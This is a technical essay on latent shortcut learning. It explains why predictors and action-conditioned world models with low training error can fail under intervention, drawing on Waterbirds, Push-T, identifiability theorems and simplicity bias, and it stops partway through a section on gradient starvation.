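# Latent Shortcut Learning: Why Predictors with Low Training Error Fail under Intervention

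## What are a latent shortcut and an intervention shift?

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model learns a rule that gives correct answers on data like its training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but not on a beach. If most training photographs of cows also show grass, a classifier can label most of them correctly by detecting grass. The same failure occurs in models that predict how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Such a model may rely on a habit of whoever collected the data, and then fail to predict the result of an action that person rarely took.

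A predictor is a trained model that maps an input to an outcome, such as a photograph to a label, or a state and an action to the next state. In most modern predictors, an encoder turns the input into a latent representation, which is a vector of numbers, and a second mapping turns that vector into the prediction. Training adjusts the model to lower the training error, the average gap between prediction and truth on the training examples. Developers also compute a held-out error, the same average on examples they set aside before training. They normally pick these at random, so that they come from the same distribution as the training examples (an "i.i.d." test set, for independent and identically distributed). A low held-out error shows that the model did more than memorise. Only a test set that differs systematically from the training data gives evidence of how the model does on data from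 another distribution.

### Shortcuts, core features and spurious features

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout (the i.i.d. test), but its accuracy fell to chance on images that broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also pass the i.i.d. test, so passing it doesn't show which rule the network learned. This network had learned to use position. A convolutional network, which applies the same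 filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned this shortcut, so the available shortcuts depend on the model as well as the data.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which of the three rules is "intended" depends on the beholder. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, run into the same difficulty with features: they count a feature as relevant if it solves the task in the intended way, and a different task would make different features relevant. Features can also be defined with less reliance on intention, by whether they still predict the outcome when the environment changes. A core feature is a property of the input that keeps its relation to the outcome across such changes, while a spurious feature predicts the outcome in the training data and then loses that relation. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training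 through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) uses the example of Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the digit is the core feature and its colour is the spurious one. Somebody still has to decide which changes of environment matter, but anyone can then make those changes and check whether a feature still predicts the outcome.

A spurious correlation can be an accident of data collection or a real regularity in the world. If a photographer's signature happens to appear on every picture of one class, better data collection would remove the correlation. Waterbirds really do spend their time near water, so a larger set of photographs would show the same link. Steinmann and colleagues count both correlations as spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics.

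### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds around this link. It combines photographs of birds from one collection with land and water scenes from another, and each image is labeled "waterbird" or "landbird". Bird type and background agree in 95% of the 4,795 training images. Of the about 240 exceptions, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

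Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(prediction correct | example belongs to g)

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on these images in the usual way, by minimising average error. It correctly classified every training image and 97.3% of test images, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, but only 60.0% of test images in its worst group. The average stays high because small groups contribute little to it. Waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the training images, so a model could get 40% of them wrong and lose only about half a percentage point of average accuracy.

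To use this measure, someone must first suspect that the predictor relies on the background, then label the background in every test image so the images can be grouped.

### What "latent" adds

In Geirhos and colleagues' sense, a shortcut is a property of the whole decision rule, from input to output. A latent shortcut is located inside the model, where the latent representation or the mapping built on it relies on a spurious feature or on a regularity in how the data-collecting agent behaved.

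Where the fault lies matters because a bad encoder and a bad final mapping can produce the same wrong answers. For Waterbirds, there is good evidence that the mapping is at fault. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks trained on the ordinary images, backgrounds included, reached a worst-group accuracy close to 94% when the background was removed from the test images. So the encoder had kept the information about the bird, and the final mapping had given the background too much weight. On another set of images, the paper describes networks that scored 0% on their worst group even though a simple linear classifier could recover the core feature from their latent representation. An encoder can also discard the core feature, and then no later stage can restore it.

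### Seeing and setting

Causal inference uses different notation for observing something and bringing it about. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x occurs, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x and leaves everything else to run as before.

The difference is easy to compute for Waterbirds. The 95% agreement holds within each bird type, so the 56 waterbirds on land are about 5% of all waterbirds. That gives about 1,100 waterbirds, a little under a quarter of the images. Roughly 85% of the training images with a water background show a waterbird, so P(waterbird | water) ≈ 0.85. If someone pasted water behind every bird in the collection, the birds themselves would not change, so P(waterbird | do(water)) is the overall share of waterbirds, about 0.23. Steinmann and colleagues interpret the bird's characteristics as a cause of both its habitat and its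 label, which makes habitat and label correlated although neither causes the other. Prediction can also fail under intervention without a common cause. If A causes B and B causes C, A can predict C quite well until somebody sets B directly.

For a model that takes actions as input, the matching question is when P(next state | history, action) equals P(next state | history, do(action)). *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives three conditions:

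- Consistency: the outcome in the log is the one that setting the logged action would have produced.
- Conditional exchangeability: given the history, the choice of action carries no further information about what each action would lead to.
- Positivity: every action to be evaluated has some chance of occurring in the data after that history.

Driving shows how exchangeability can fail. A driver may brake for a pedestrian whom the car's camera has missed. Braking is then correlated with pedestrians in the log, and a model trained on the log will predict a pedestrian whenever its input action is "brake". *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states that, in general, conditioning on an action is equivalent to intervening only if the logged action carries no information about the world beyond the history.

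Papers on world models often use "counterfactual" for any prediction about an action that nobody took. In the stricter sense, a counterfactual also uses what actually happened, such as where a car that braked and skidded would have ended up if it had steered. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, illustrates the difference with a random number U drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. In one world, both available actions lead to the outcome U. In another, one action leads to U and the other to −U. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds, but switching actions changes nothing in the first world and flips the sign of the outcome in the second. Many tests of world models take place in simulators, and the distinction disappears if the simulator is deterministic and its state is known, because no randomness remains to infer.

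An intervention shift is a change in distribution caused by setting a variable, such as an action, a background or a physical constant. It differs from a passive change in the mix of inputs. If a new batch of bird photographs comes mostly from the coast, it contains more water backgrounds and more waterbirds, but the background may still predict the type of bird equally well, so a classifier that uses only the background need not lose accuracy. If someone instead chooses each background by tossing a coin, the background no longer predicts the type of bird, and the same classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%.

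The two overlap more than this suggests. Sagawa and colleagues define a group shift as any re-mixing of the groups, and the coin-toss dataset is one such re-mixing, so the right weights on the original images would imitate it. But re-weighting cannot supply a combination that is missing from the data, such as a value of friction that the training environment never had, or an action that nobody ever took in a given state. The second running example involves a missing combination of this kind.

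### Push-T and how a world model learns it

A world model predicts how an environment changes in response to actions, and is used for planning or for training an agent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, not only how observations vary together.

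Push-T is a simulated two-dimensional task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose. The training data come from a behaviour policy, meaning the rule, person or agent that chose the logged actions. For *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) made 18,500 training trajectories by replaying expert demonstrations with various amounts of noise. An expert who is far from the block moves towards it in order to push it. As Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AnyGoal*, the logs therefore tie states far from the block to actions that approach it, and a model may learn this pattern in the expert's behaviour instead of the effect of the action. They built a companion task, Avoid-T, in which the agent has to keep away from the block. The physics is the same, and the individual positions and movements are familiar from the training data, but their combinations are rare there.

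Predictors trained on Push-T and Waterbirds thus fail under intervention for different reasons. In Waterbirds, the data link background and label through a cause that an intervention bypasses, so the association doesn't show what the intervention would do. In Push-T, the model gets roughly the same view of the scene as the expert, so hidden causes are a minor problem. The problem there is a lack of positivity, because the log contains almost no examples of moving away from the block.

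Several models in the later evidence are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA predicts the latent representation of the next observation rather than its pixels. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) expresses the hope that the future is easier to predict in a learned representation than in raw observations, and that requiring predictability will make the representation meaningful. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced a fairly simple JEPA of the same name. One training step goes as follows.

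1. The encoder turns the current frame oₜ into a latent vector zₜ, and the frame that actually followed into zₜ₊₁.
2. A second network takes zₜ and the logged action aₜ and outputs a guess ẑₜ₊₁.
3. The prediction loss is the squared distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², and training adjusts both networks to shrink it.
4. A further term in the loss keeps the latent vectors spread out.

The last step is needed because training also adjusts the encoder that produces the target in step 3. The encoder could make prediction perfect by mapping every frame to the same vector, but the predictions would then be useless, a failure called collapse. LeWorldModel prevents collapse by projecting a batch of latent vectors onto 1,024 random directions and penalising the encoder when the values along those directions depart from a bell curve, as they would if all the vectors were the same.

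Collapse can be partial. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes an encoder that, in scenes where little of the image responds to actions, discards the pusher and the objects but still meets the prediction objective. The latent shortcut in this case is in the encoder itself.

Four models recur in the evidence:

- LeWorldModel trains encoder and prediction network together from pixels, with two loss terms and about 15 million parameters.
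- DINO-WM borrows a large pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, and freezes it, which rules out collapse, and trains only the prediction network.
- PLDM, like LeWorldModel, learns both parts from pixels, but with a seven-term loss that is harder to tune.
- DreamerV3 is not a JEPA: it encodes images into discrete categories, predicts future states and rewards, and trains an agent on the imagined trajectories.

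### How a planner uses the model

A separate planner uses the trained JEPA world model to search for actions. It encodes the current image and an image of the goal, then draws many random action sequences. It runs each sequence through the model, feeding every predicted latent vector back in with the next action. It scores the sequence by the squared distance ‖ẑₙ − g‖² between the last predicted vector ẑₙ and the goal's vector g. The planner uses the lowest-scoring sequences to set the distribution for the next random batch, and repeats. This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. For Push-T, Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences per round, keep the best 30 and run up to 30 rounds, so a single plan may require evaluating 9,000 sequences. Each sequence covers 25 steps of the environment. The agent carries out the best sequence found, takes a new observation and replans.

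The planner draws its first batch of action sequences from a normal distribution centred on zero, regardless of where the block is. Many of these sequences lead away from the block, where the expert rarely went. Planning sets actions, so each candidate sequence is a do(a), and the quality of the planner's choice depends on how well the model predicts the outcomes of candidates, most of which the planner will reject.

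Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, put the mismatch in terms of a comparison. Let ẑ(a) and ẑ(a′) be the predicted outcomes of two actions from one state. The planner prefers a when

D = ‖ẑ(a) − g‖² − ‖ẑ(a′) − g‖²

is negative, and a′ when it is positive. The log, however, shows one action for each state. A model can match every logged outcome and still get the sign of D wrong, because the training loss never touched the prediction for the other action. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) derives the same possibility for a simplified class of environments: where the logged action barely varies once the state is fixed, accurate prediction on the behaviour policy's own actions can coexist with much larger errors on the alternatives.

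## Why does low training error not rule out a shortcut?

Two predictors can make the same predictions for every logged transition and still make different predictions about what would happen if someone acted differently. How much those predictions can differ depends on how closely the behaviour policy tied its actions to the state.

### What a model can learn without the action

Suppose the environment moves from state s to state s′ under action a with probability T(s′|s,a), and the behaviour policy picks a with probability π(a|s). A model that receives only the state has to predict s′ without knowing a. In the log, the distribution of s′ given s is

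T^π(s′|s) = ∫ T(s′|s,a) π(a|s) da.

This is the behaviour-averaged transition, which weights the outcome of each action by how often the policy takes it in that state. If the policy takes nearly the same action a* whenever it visits s, almost all the weight falls on a*, and the integral is very close to T(s′|s,a*), the outcome of the logged action. The model then matches the log without any information about the action.

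*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* splits the error of a predictor that ignores the action into two parts. Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution equals the true one. The first part is the mutual information between action and outcome, which is how much the action reveals about the outcome once the history is fixed. Training cannot remove this part. The second part is the gap between the prediction and the outcome distribution averaged over actions. Both parts depend on which actions the test includes.

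For example, suppose one action always moves a block left, another always moves it right, and an operator chooses left 99% of the time. The best action-blind model predicts "left" with probability 0.99, and its average error on the logged data is 0.056. If a coin toss chooses the action instead, the same model's error rises to 2.3. About 0.7 of that is unavoidable for any action-blind model, and the other 1.6 comes from having learned the operator's habit.

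### A worked example

Let the state be a single number z, and let the environment and the behaviour policy follow

z′ = 0.2z + 0.6a + noise,  a = 0.5z.

Substituting the policy into the first equation gives 0.2z + 0.3z = 0.5z. A predictor that outputs 0.5z and ignores the action therefore has exactly the same error on the log as the true rule, namely the environment's own noise. Many other predictors do equally well: pz + qa fits the log whenever p + 0.5q = 0.5. Three of them, with their predictions for the logged action and for its opposite, are:

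| Predictor | At a = 0.5z | At a = −0.5z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2z + 0.6a (the truth) | 0.5z | −0.1z |
| 0.5z (ignores the action) | 0.5z | 0.5z |
| 0.8z − 0.6a (reverses the action's effect) | 0.5z | 1.1z |

The last predictor responds to the action as strongly as the true rule does, but in the wrong direction. Suppose a planner starts at z = 1 with a target of 0. With the true rule, it picks a = −1/3 and lands on 0 on average. With the predictor that ignores the action, every action has the same predicted outcome, so the planner's choice is arbitrary. With the reversed predictor, it picks a = 4/3 because the predictor gives 0 for that action, but on average it stays at 1. Copying the logged action would have been better, since that leads to 0.5.

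Real behaviour policies are rarely deterministic. Let the logged action be a = 0.5z + ση, where η is noise with unit variance and σ = 0.1. The action-blind predictor now misses the term 0.6 × 0.1η, which adds 0.36 × 0.01 = 0.0036 to its mean squared error. This excess error is proportional to σ², so at σ = 1 it would be 0.36, which is 100 times as large.

An excess error of 0.0036 is easy to overlook. If the environment's own noise has variance 0.25, the true rule has an error of 0.25 and the shortcut has an error of 0.2536. More data solves the problem for someone who knows that the true rule is linear, unless σ = 0. In an ordinary regression on n transitions, the standard error of the estimated action effect is 0.5/(σ√n). Reducing it to a tenth of the true effect takes about 6,900 transitions at σ = 0.1 and about 70 at σ = 1.

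A neural network is not guaranteed to be linear. At z = 1, the action −0.5 lies ten standard deviations from the logged average, so in practice even a huge log will never contain that combination, and the network's output there is an extrapolation.

### When does training recover the true dynamics?

A JEPA has a harder task than this regression because it must also learn the latent representation in which it predicts. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues ask when training recovers both the state and the effect of actions. The true state z is a d-dimensional vector with a standard Gaussian distribution, so its variance is one in every direction. The next state is Az + Ba plus noise, where a is the action and A and B are matrices. The model receives only an observation x = g(z), where g is unknown and possibly very nonlinear but loses no information.

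An encoder h and a predictor F minimise the expected value of ‖h(xₜ₊₁) − F(h(xₜ), aₜ)‖², subject to the constraint that the encoder's output follows a standard Gaussian distribution. LeWorldModel approximates this constraint with a loss term that keeps its latent vectors spread out.

The result depends on two quantities, which Zhang and colleagues call margins:

- Representation margin: γ = λmin(R) − λmax(R)², where R is the covariance of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. λmin and λmax are its smallest and largest eigenvalues, the shares of variance that a perfect model could predict in the least and most predictable directions.
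- Transition margin: ρ = λmin(E[Cov(a|z)]), the variance that the action still has once the state is fixed, in the direction where it varies least. This is the conditional action variation, expressed as one number.

The square in the first formula accounts for nonlinear functions of the state. If the most predictable direction of the state is 90% predictable, a nonlinear function of it, such as its square, can be up to 81% predictable. The encoder might then lower its loss by representing this function instead of another direction of the state that is only 50% predictable, but a positive γ rules this out.

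Theorem 1 states that if both margins are positive, every encoder and predictor that reach the lowest possible loss satisfy

h(g(z)) = Qz and F(y,a) = QAQᵀy + QBa for every y and a,

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. So the latent representation is the true state up to a change of axes, and the predictor is right for all actions, including unusual ones. The proof has four steps.

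1. For any fixed encoder, the best predictor outputs the average next latent vector given the current one and the action. Minimising the loss then amounts to choosing the encoder whose output is most predictable.
2. The proof splits the encoder's output into a linear part and nonlinear parts. No nonlinear part can be more than λmax(R)² predictable.
3. With γ > 0, every linear direction beats every nonlinear one, so the best encoder is linear. The Gaussian constraint then forces it to be a rotation or reflection.
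4. With ρ > 0, every combination of state and action has some probability density in the data. Two continuous functions that agree on such data agree everywhere, so the predictor has to be right for every action.

In the last step, any positive amount of action noise is enough, but only for a model that reaches the exact minimum on infinite data.

Theorem 3 covers predictors that come close to the minimum training error. Let ρ be the variance of the logged actions around the behaviour policy's average action in each state, measured in the direction where they vary least. For every δ > 0, there is a continuous predictor whose excess error is δ on the policy's actions and δ/ρ on a broader set of actions with the same average in each state but unit variance around it. This predictor is the correct one plus a term equal to √(δ/ρ) times the gap between the action and the policy's average, measured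 in that same direction. The gap has variance ρ in the log, so the excess error there is (δ/ρ) × ρ = δ. On the broader set the variance is 1, so the excess error is δ/ρ.

The action-blind predictor in the worked example is one of these constructions. It equals the true rule minus 0.6(a − 0.5z), with δ = 0.0036, ρ = 0.01 and δ/ρ = 0.36. The theorem proves that such predictors exist, but not that training finds them, and it gives no upper bound on how bad a predictor with error δ can be.

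Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to see whether the predicted failure occurs. States, actions and observations each had two dimensions, and four nonlinear maps turned states into observations. They did five runs per map, each with 100,000 transitions. In the main experiment they varied σ from 0 to 1 in the policy a = √(1−σ²)Kz + ση, where K is a 45-degree rotation. The factor √(1−σ²) keeps the distribution of actions the same at every σ, so a histogram of the logged actions would look the same whether the state determines the action completely (σ = 0) or not at all (σ = 1).

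At σ = 0, the networks predicted accurately for the policy's own actions but had large errors for other actions. The data at σ = 0 determine only the sum A + BK, so the networks could not separate the state's effect from the action's, just as p + 0.5q = 0.5 determined only a sum. Errors for other actions fell as σ rose. The representation stayed accurate at every σ, so the errors came from the predictor, not the encoder.

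Planning was worse as a result. A planner chose among 210 action sequences by their predicted endpoints. At least one sequence reached each goal exactly, so a planner with a perfect model would have made no error. On average, the chosen sequence ended far from the goal when σ was low and almost exactly on it when σ was high.

A separate experiment raised γ from negative to positive while keeping the actions fully random. A positive γ was enough for recovery, but the errors shrank smoothly, with no jump at zero.

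The theorems' assumptions are far from the conditions in Push-T. The dynamics are linear, with no contacts, and each observation reveals the full state, whereas a single camera frame hides velocity. The theorems also don't specify how much data a given margin requires. One number, ρ, can describe the Gaussian policy's action variation because that variation is the same in every state. A Push-T expert may vary its actions a lot near the block and very little far from it, and an average over states would hide the difference. I expect the direction of the effect to carry over to such tasks, but not the factor 1/ρ.

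### Actions nobody tried

In Zhang and colleagues' model, nothing hidden influences the behaviour policy, and the only obstacle to learning the effect of actions is a lack of variation. In the extreme case, the log contains no examples of an action. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* illustrates this with two small environments. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2 in both, while action 1 gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The behaviour policy always takes action 0, so the two logs are identical, however long they run.

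A learner that has only the log must behave the same way in both environments. If it takes action 1 with probability p, it falls short of the best possible payoff by (1−p)/2 in the first environment and by p/2 in the second. The larger shortfall is at least 1/4 for every p, and more logs from the same policy can't reduce this bound. A single trial of action 1, which that policy never takes, shows the learner which environment it is in and brings the shortfall to zero.

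The same limit applies when an agent plans with a world model and does badly. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the agent's episodes, however many there are, may not be enough to determine whether the planner or the model was at fault. The model can be exact on everything the agent experienced and wrong only about actions the agent never took.

Zhu and colleagues also show that the size of the prediction error is a poor guide to the quality of decisions. An arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. A model can also be as wrong as possible about the next state and still value every policy correctly, if its errors concern details that don't affect the reward.

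### A hidden common cause

Even a log that covers every action doesn't rule out a shortcut if the person choosing the actions knew something the log omits. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* again gives a minimal example, in which a demonstrator sees a coin toss Z that the model never receives and chooses the action A = Z. The outcome Y equals A in one environment, where the action causes it, and Z in another, where the action has no effect on it.

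In both logs, the action A and the outcome are 0 together half the time and 1 together half the time. If someone sets A = 1, the outcome is certain to be 1 in the first environment but is 1 with probability one half in the second. A model trained on either log will learn that the outcome depends strongly on the action, a dependence that is real in the first environment and wholly spurious in the second. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian outside the camera's view produces this kind of log.

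Not knowing an object's mass or friction makes a robot's predictions uncertain, but, as *WhatIf* points out, it biases the estimated effect of an action only if the missing information also influenced the choice of action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat steered through an unseen current. The estimated effect of steering is biased if a skipper feels the current and steers against it, but not if an autopilot steers from the same camera images as the model, with some random exploration.

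More of the skipper's logs would only make the biased estimate more precise. Randomly chosen actions would remove the bias, as would recording what the skipper felt.

### What would have happened this time

Both problems so far concern interventional questions, which are about the average result of setting an action. A counterfactual question, in the strict sense, is about one past event. For example, where would the boat have ended up on another heading in the same current? The answer helps distinguish a bad decision from bad luck, but a planner doesn't normally need it to choose its next action.

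*Counterfactual World Models* proves that logged transitions alone cannot answer the counterfactual question. Its example is a variant of the one in *WhatIf*, with the random number U now spread evenly between 0 and 1. In two models of the world, action a produces the outcome U. Switching to action a′ leaves the outcome at U in the first model and changes it to 1 − U in the second. The models have the same distribution of outcomes for each action (equal marginals), but they pair the outcomes differently. If the outcome under a was 0.9, the outcome under a′ would have been 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second.

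If we can't tell the models apart, the safest guess is 0.5 whatever outcome we observe. The pairing also matters for judging risk, because switching from a to a′ leaves the average outcome unchanged in both models, but in the second it lowers the outcome in half of all cases.

The general proof relabels the noise in a generative model. For each state and action, the model has an invertible function that turns a random draw, the noise, into an outcome. To answer a counterfactual question, the model inverts the function for the actual action to recover the draw from the observed outcome, then applies the function for the alternative action to that draw.

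Suppose we relabel the draws for one action only, in a way that preserves their overall distribution, such as flipping the sign of a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The counterfactual answer changes, but every outcome distribution stays the same, and so does every score that depends only on those distributions, including likelihood and calibration. Even infinite data, a perfect model and randomised actions can't show which answer is right, because each event reveals the outcome of only one action.

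Something else must supply the pairing. A simulator can replay the same disturbance under two actions. Failing that, one can make an assumption about how disturbances work. *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the disturbance push on the system separately, as a propeller and a current do. It then estimates the outcome under a′ as

ẑₜ₊₁(a′) = zₜ₊₁ + μ(zₜ,a′) − μ(zₜ,aₜ),

where μ is an ordinary world model. This residual-reuse rule takes the outcome that occurred and adds the predicted effect of switching actions. It is exact when the effects of action and disturbance simply add up, and it is the only rule that is exact in every such world. In smooth physical systems the two also interact, because each changes the state on which the other acts. Over a short transition of duration h, the resulting squared error is a share of the disturbance's variance that shrinks in proportion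 to h².

The rule can't correct a latent shortcut in μ. In the worked example, suppose z = 1, a = 0.5 and the observed next state is 0.8, so the disturbance added 0.3. For the action −0.5, the true rule gives 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is the right answer. The action-blind predictor had the same residual on the observed event, but it gives 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8 because it predicts that switching actions has no effect.

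In tests on four simulators, with actions drawn at random from the full range, residual reuse raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. An oracle with the exact simulator, but without the outcome that had occurred, reached about 50%. Residual reuse failed on the velocity of the block in Push-T, where its assumption doesn't hold because the velocity depends on whether the pusher makes contact. There it did worse than ignoring the outcome, even with exact averages from the simulator in place of a learned model.

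In the same experiments, choosing among model configurations by held-out error lowered that error by 8–17% in every case. Counterfactual accuracy improved or held steady in five of six environments. In Push-T, however, the predicted effect of the action on the pusher became less accurate even though held-out error fell. When actions varied freely, held-out error was therefore a fairly good but not reliable guide to how well a model predicted the effects of actions.

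### Equal held-out scores

Image classifiers can have the same problem even when no actions are involved. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. The three rules for telling stars from moons are examples of such predictors.

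The introductory example is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.4 per day and D = 5 days, so the two versions fit the early case counts equally well. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 15% in the second. An intervention that shortens the infectious period would also have different effects in the two versions.

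D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. They found a similar pattern in models that diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs, whose held-out scores were nearly equal but whose scores on images from a type of camera absent from the training data differed much more.

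Some of this variation may be unrelated to a spurious feature, since pixelation also destroys useful detail. But a developer could not have used the held-out score to predict which of the 50 networks would perform best on pixelated images.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the predictor with the best held-out score fails elsewhere. Either could occur on Waterbirds. If the bird is clearly visible in every photograph, a classifier that uses only the bird can score as well as any that also uses the background, so the problem is underspecification. If some birds are small or blurred, the background helps to identify them, and a classifier that ignores it will have a lower average score on images like the training set. Selecting models by held-out accuracy then favours the shortcut.

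## Why do networks rely on a spurious feature when the right one is also available?

In Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the bird could fit the training data better than one that used only the background, because the background doesn't always match the bird. Ordinary training still produces networks that rely heavily on the background, so part of the explanation must be how training favors some features over others. Some known mechanisms determine which feature a network learns first, and others keep the second feature from influencing its predictions as much.

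### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They built a task in which they could set the two separately. Each example has a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, both numbers that tend to be positive for one class and negative for the other. Each feature also has its own random direction w in a 100-dimensional space and an amplification factor α. The input is the sum

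x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c.

A linear classifier could recover either number from x at any amplification α. A larger α only makes the feature take up more of the input, as a background takes up more of a photograph than a bird does.

Even the statistically optimal classifier makes some use of both features, so Hermann and colleagues defined shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the optimal classifier. In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, but the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much. Networks were biased towards the shortcut, and deeper networks more so. Networks with one hidden layer of linear units had little bias, whereas those with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, had a clear bias.

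To explain the difference, they used the neural tangent kernel. This is a function K(x, x′) that measures how much a small training step on example x′ changes the network's output on x. In a very wide network the kernel barely changes during training. If the loss is the squared error, learning then splits into independent directions, the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and the error along direction i shrinks as

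e^(−ηλᵢt),

where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λᵢ is the direction's eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the error along the second direction is still at 61% of its starting value when the first has fallen below 1%.

The theorems concern how fast the learned function changes as one feature's scale changes. In a linear network, both features have the same effect. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product αμ has the larger effect, where α is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% (μ = 1.04) and the core feature 90% (μ = 1.28), the shortcut has the larger effect once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The theorems establish which feature has the larger effect but not how much larger it is, because the proof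 approximates the ReLU kernel, assumes tightly clustered classes, and finds a difference only in the ninth derivative.

The experiments on photographs are stronger evidence. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on these images rose when they made the background less available, but no less predictive, by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour. In a world model that predicts latent vectors, the most available features may be those that hardly change between frames.

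### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be hard to learn because of the shape of the decision boundary it requires. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. A "linear" feature, positive for one class and negative for the other, needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

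In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 50-dimensional data with one linear feature and 49 slab features, each of which fully determined the label. To find out which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, breaking its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features changed neither their accuracy nor the distribution of their raw scores. The result was similar with 249 slab features. The networks could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was absent.

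A theorem covers a stylised version with a single 3-slab feature, for which one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 or +1. It shows that after a few training steps, a network with one hidden layer puts roughly √d times as much weight on the linear feature as on the slab, where d is the input dimension. At the first gradient step, a network with small random weights gets a strong signal from the linear feature but almost none from the slab, because both classes have an average slab value of zero and the slab feature therefore has no linear correlation with the label.

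Networks can prefer the simple feature even when it is less predictive. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, and kept the slab features perfectly predictive. Their networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95% on held-out data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. In this case, a developer who suspected the problem could have detected it by training a second network without the linear feature and seeing it score 100% on held-out data.

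It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary photographs, because nobody can list a photograph's features and count the pieces in their boundaries. Shah and colleagues came closest to testing this, using images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

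Simplicity bias favours shortcuts, but it also keeps networks from fitting noise, so removing it altogether would be a mistake. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports experiments that varied the strength of this bias in CLIP models, which are large image models trained on captioned pictures. Performance was best at different strengths for different tasks, such as ordinary classification, classification of unfamiliar kinds of image, and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs.

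### Gradient starvation

Learning the easy feature first would do little harm if the network then learned the other one. A very wide network trained with squared error does learn the other one, because the directions it learns don't interfere with one another. They do interfere under the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise.

For two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the network's score for the right class relative to the wrong one. The size of the example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

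1 / (1 + e^m).

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to an example's margin m has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at the start of training, when m = 0, and about 0.007 at m = 5. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no further influence on training, even if the network relied on the wrong feature.

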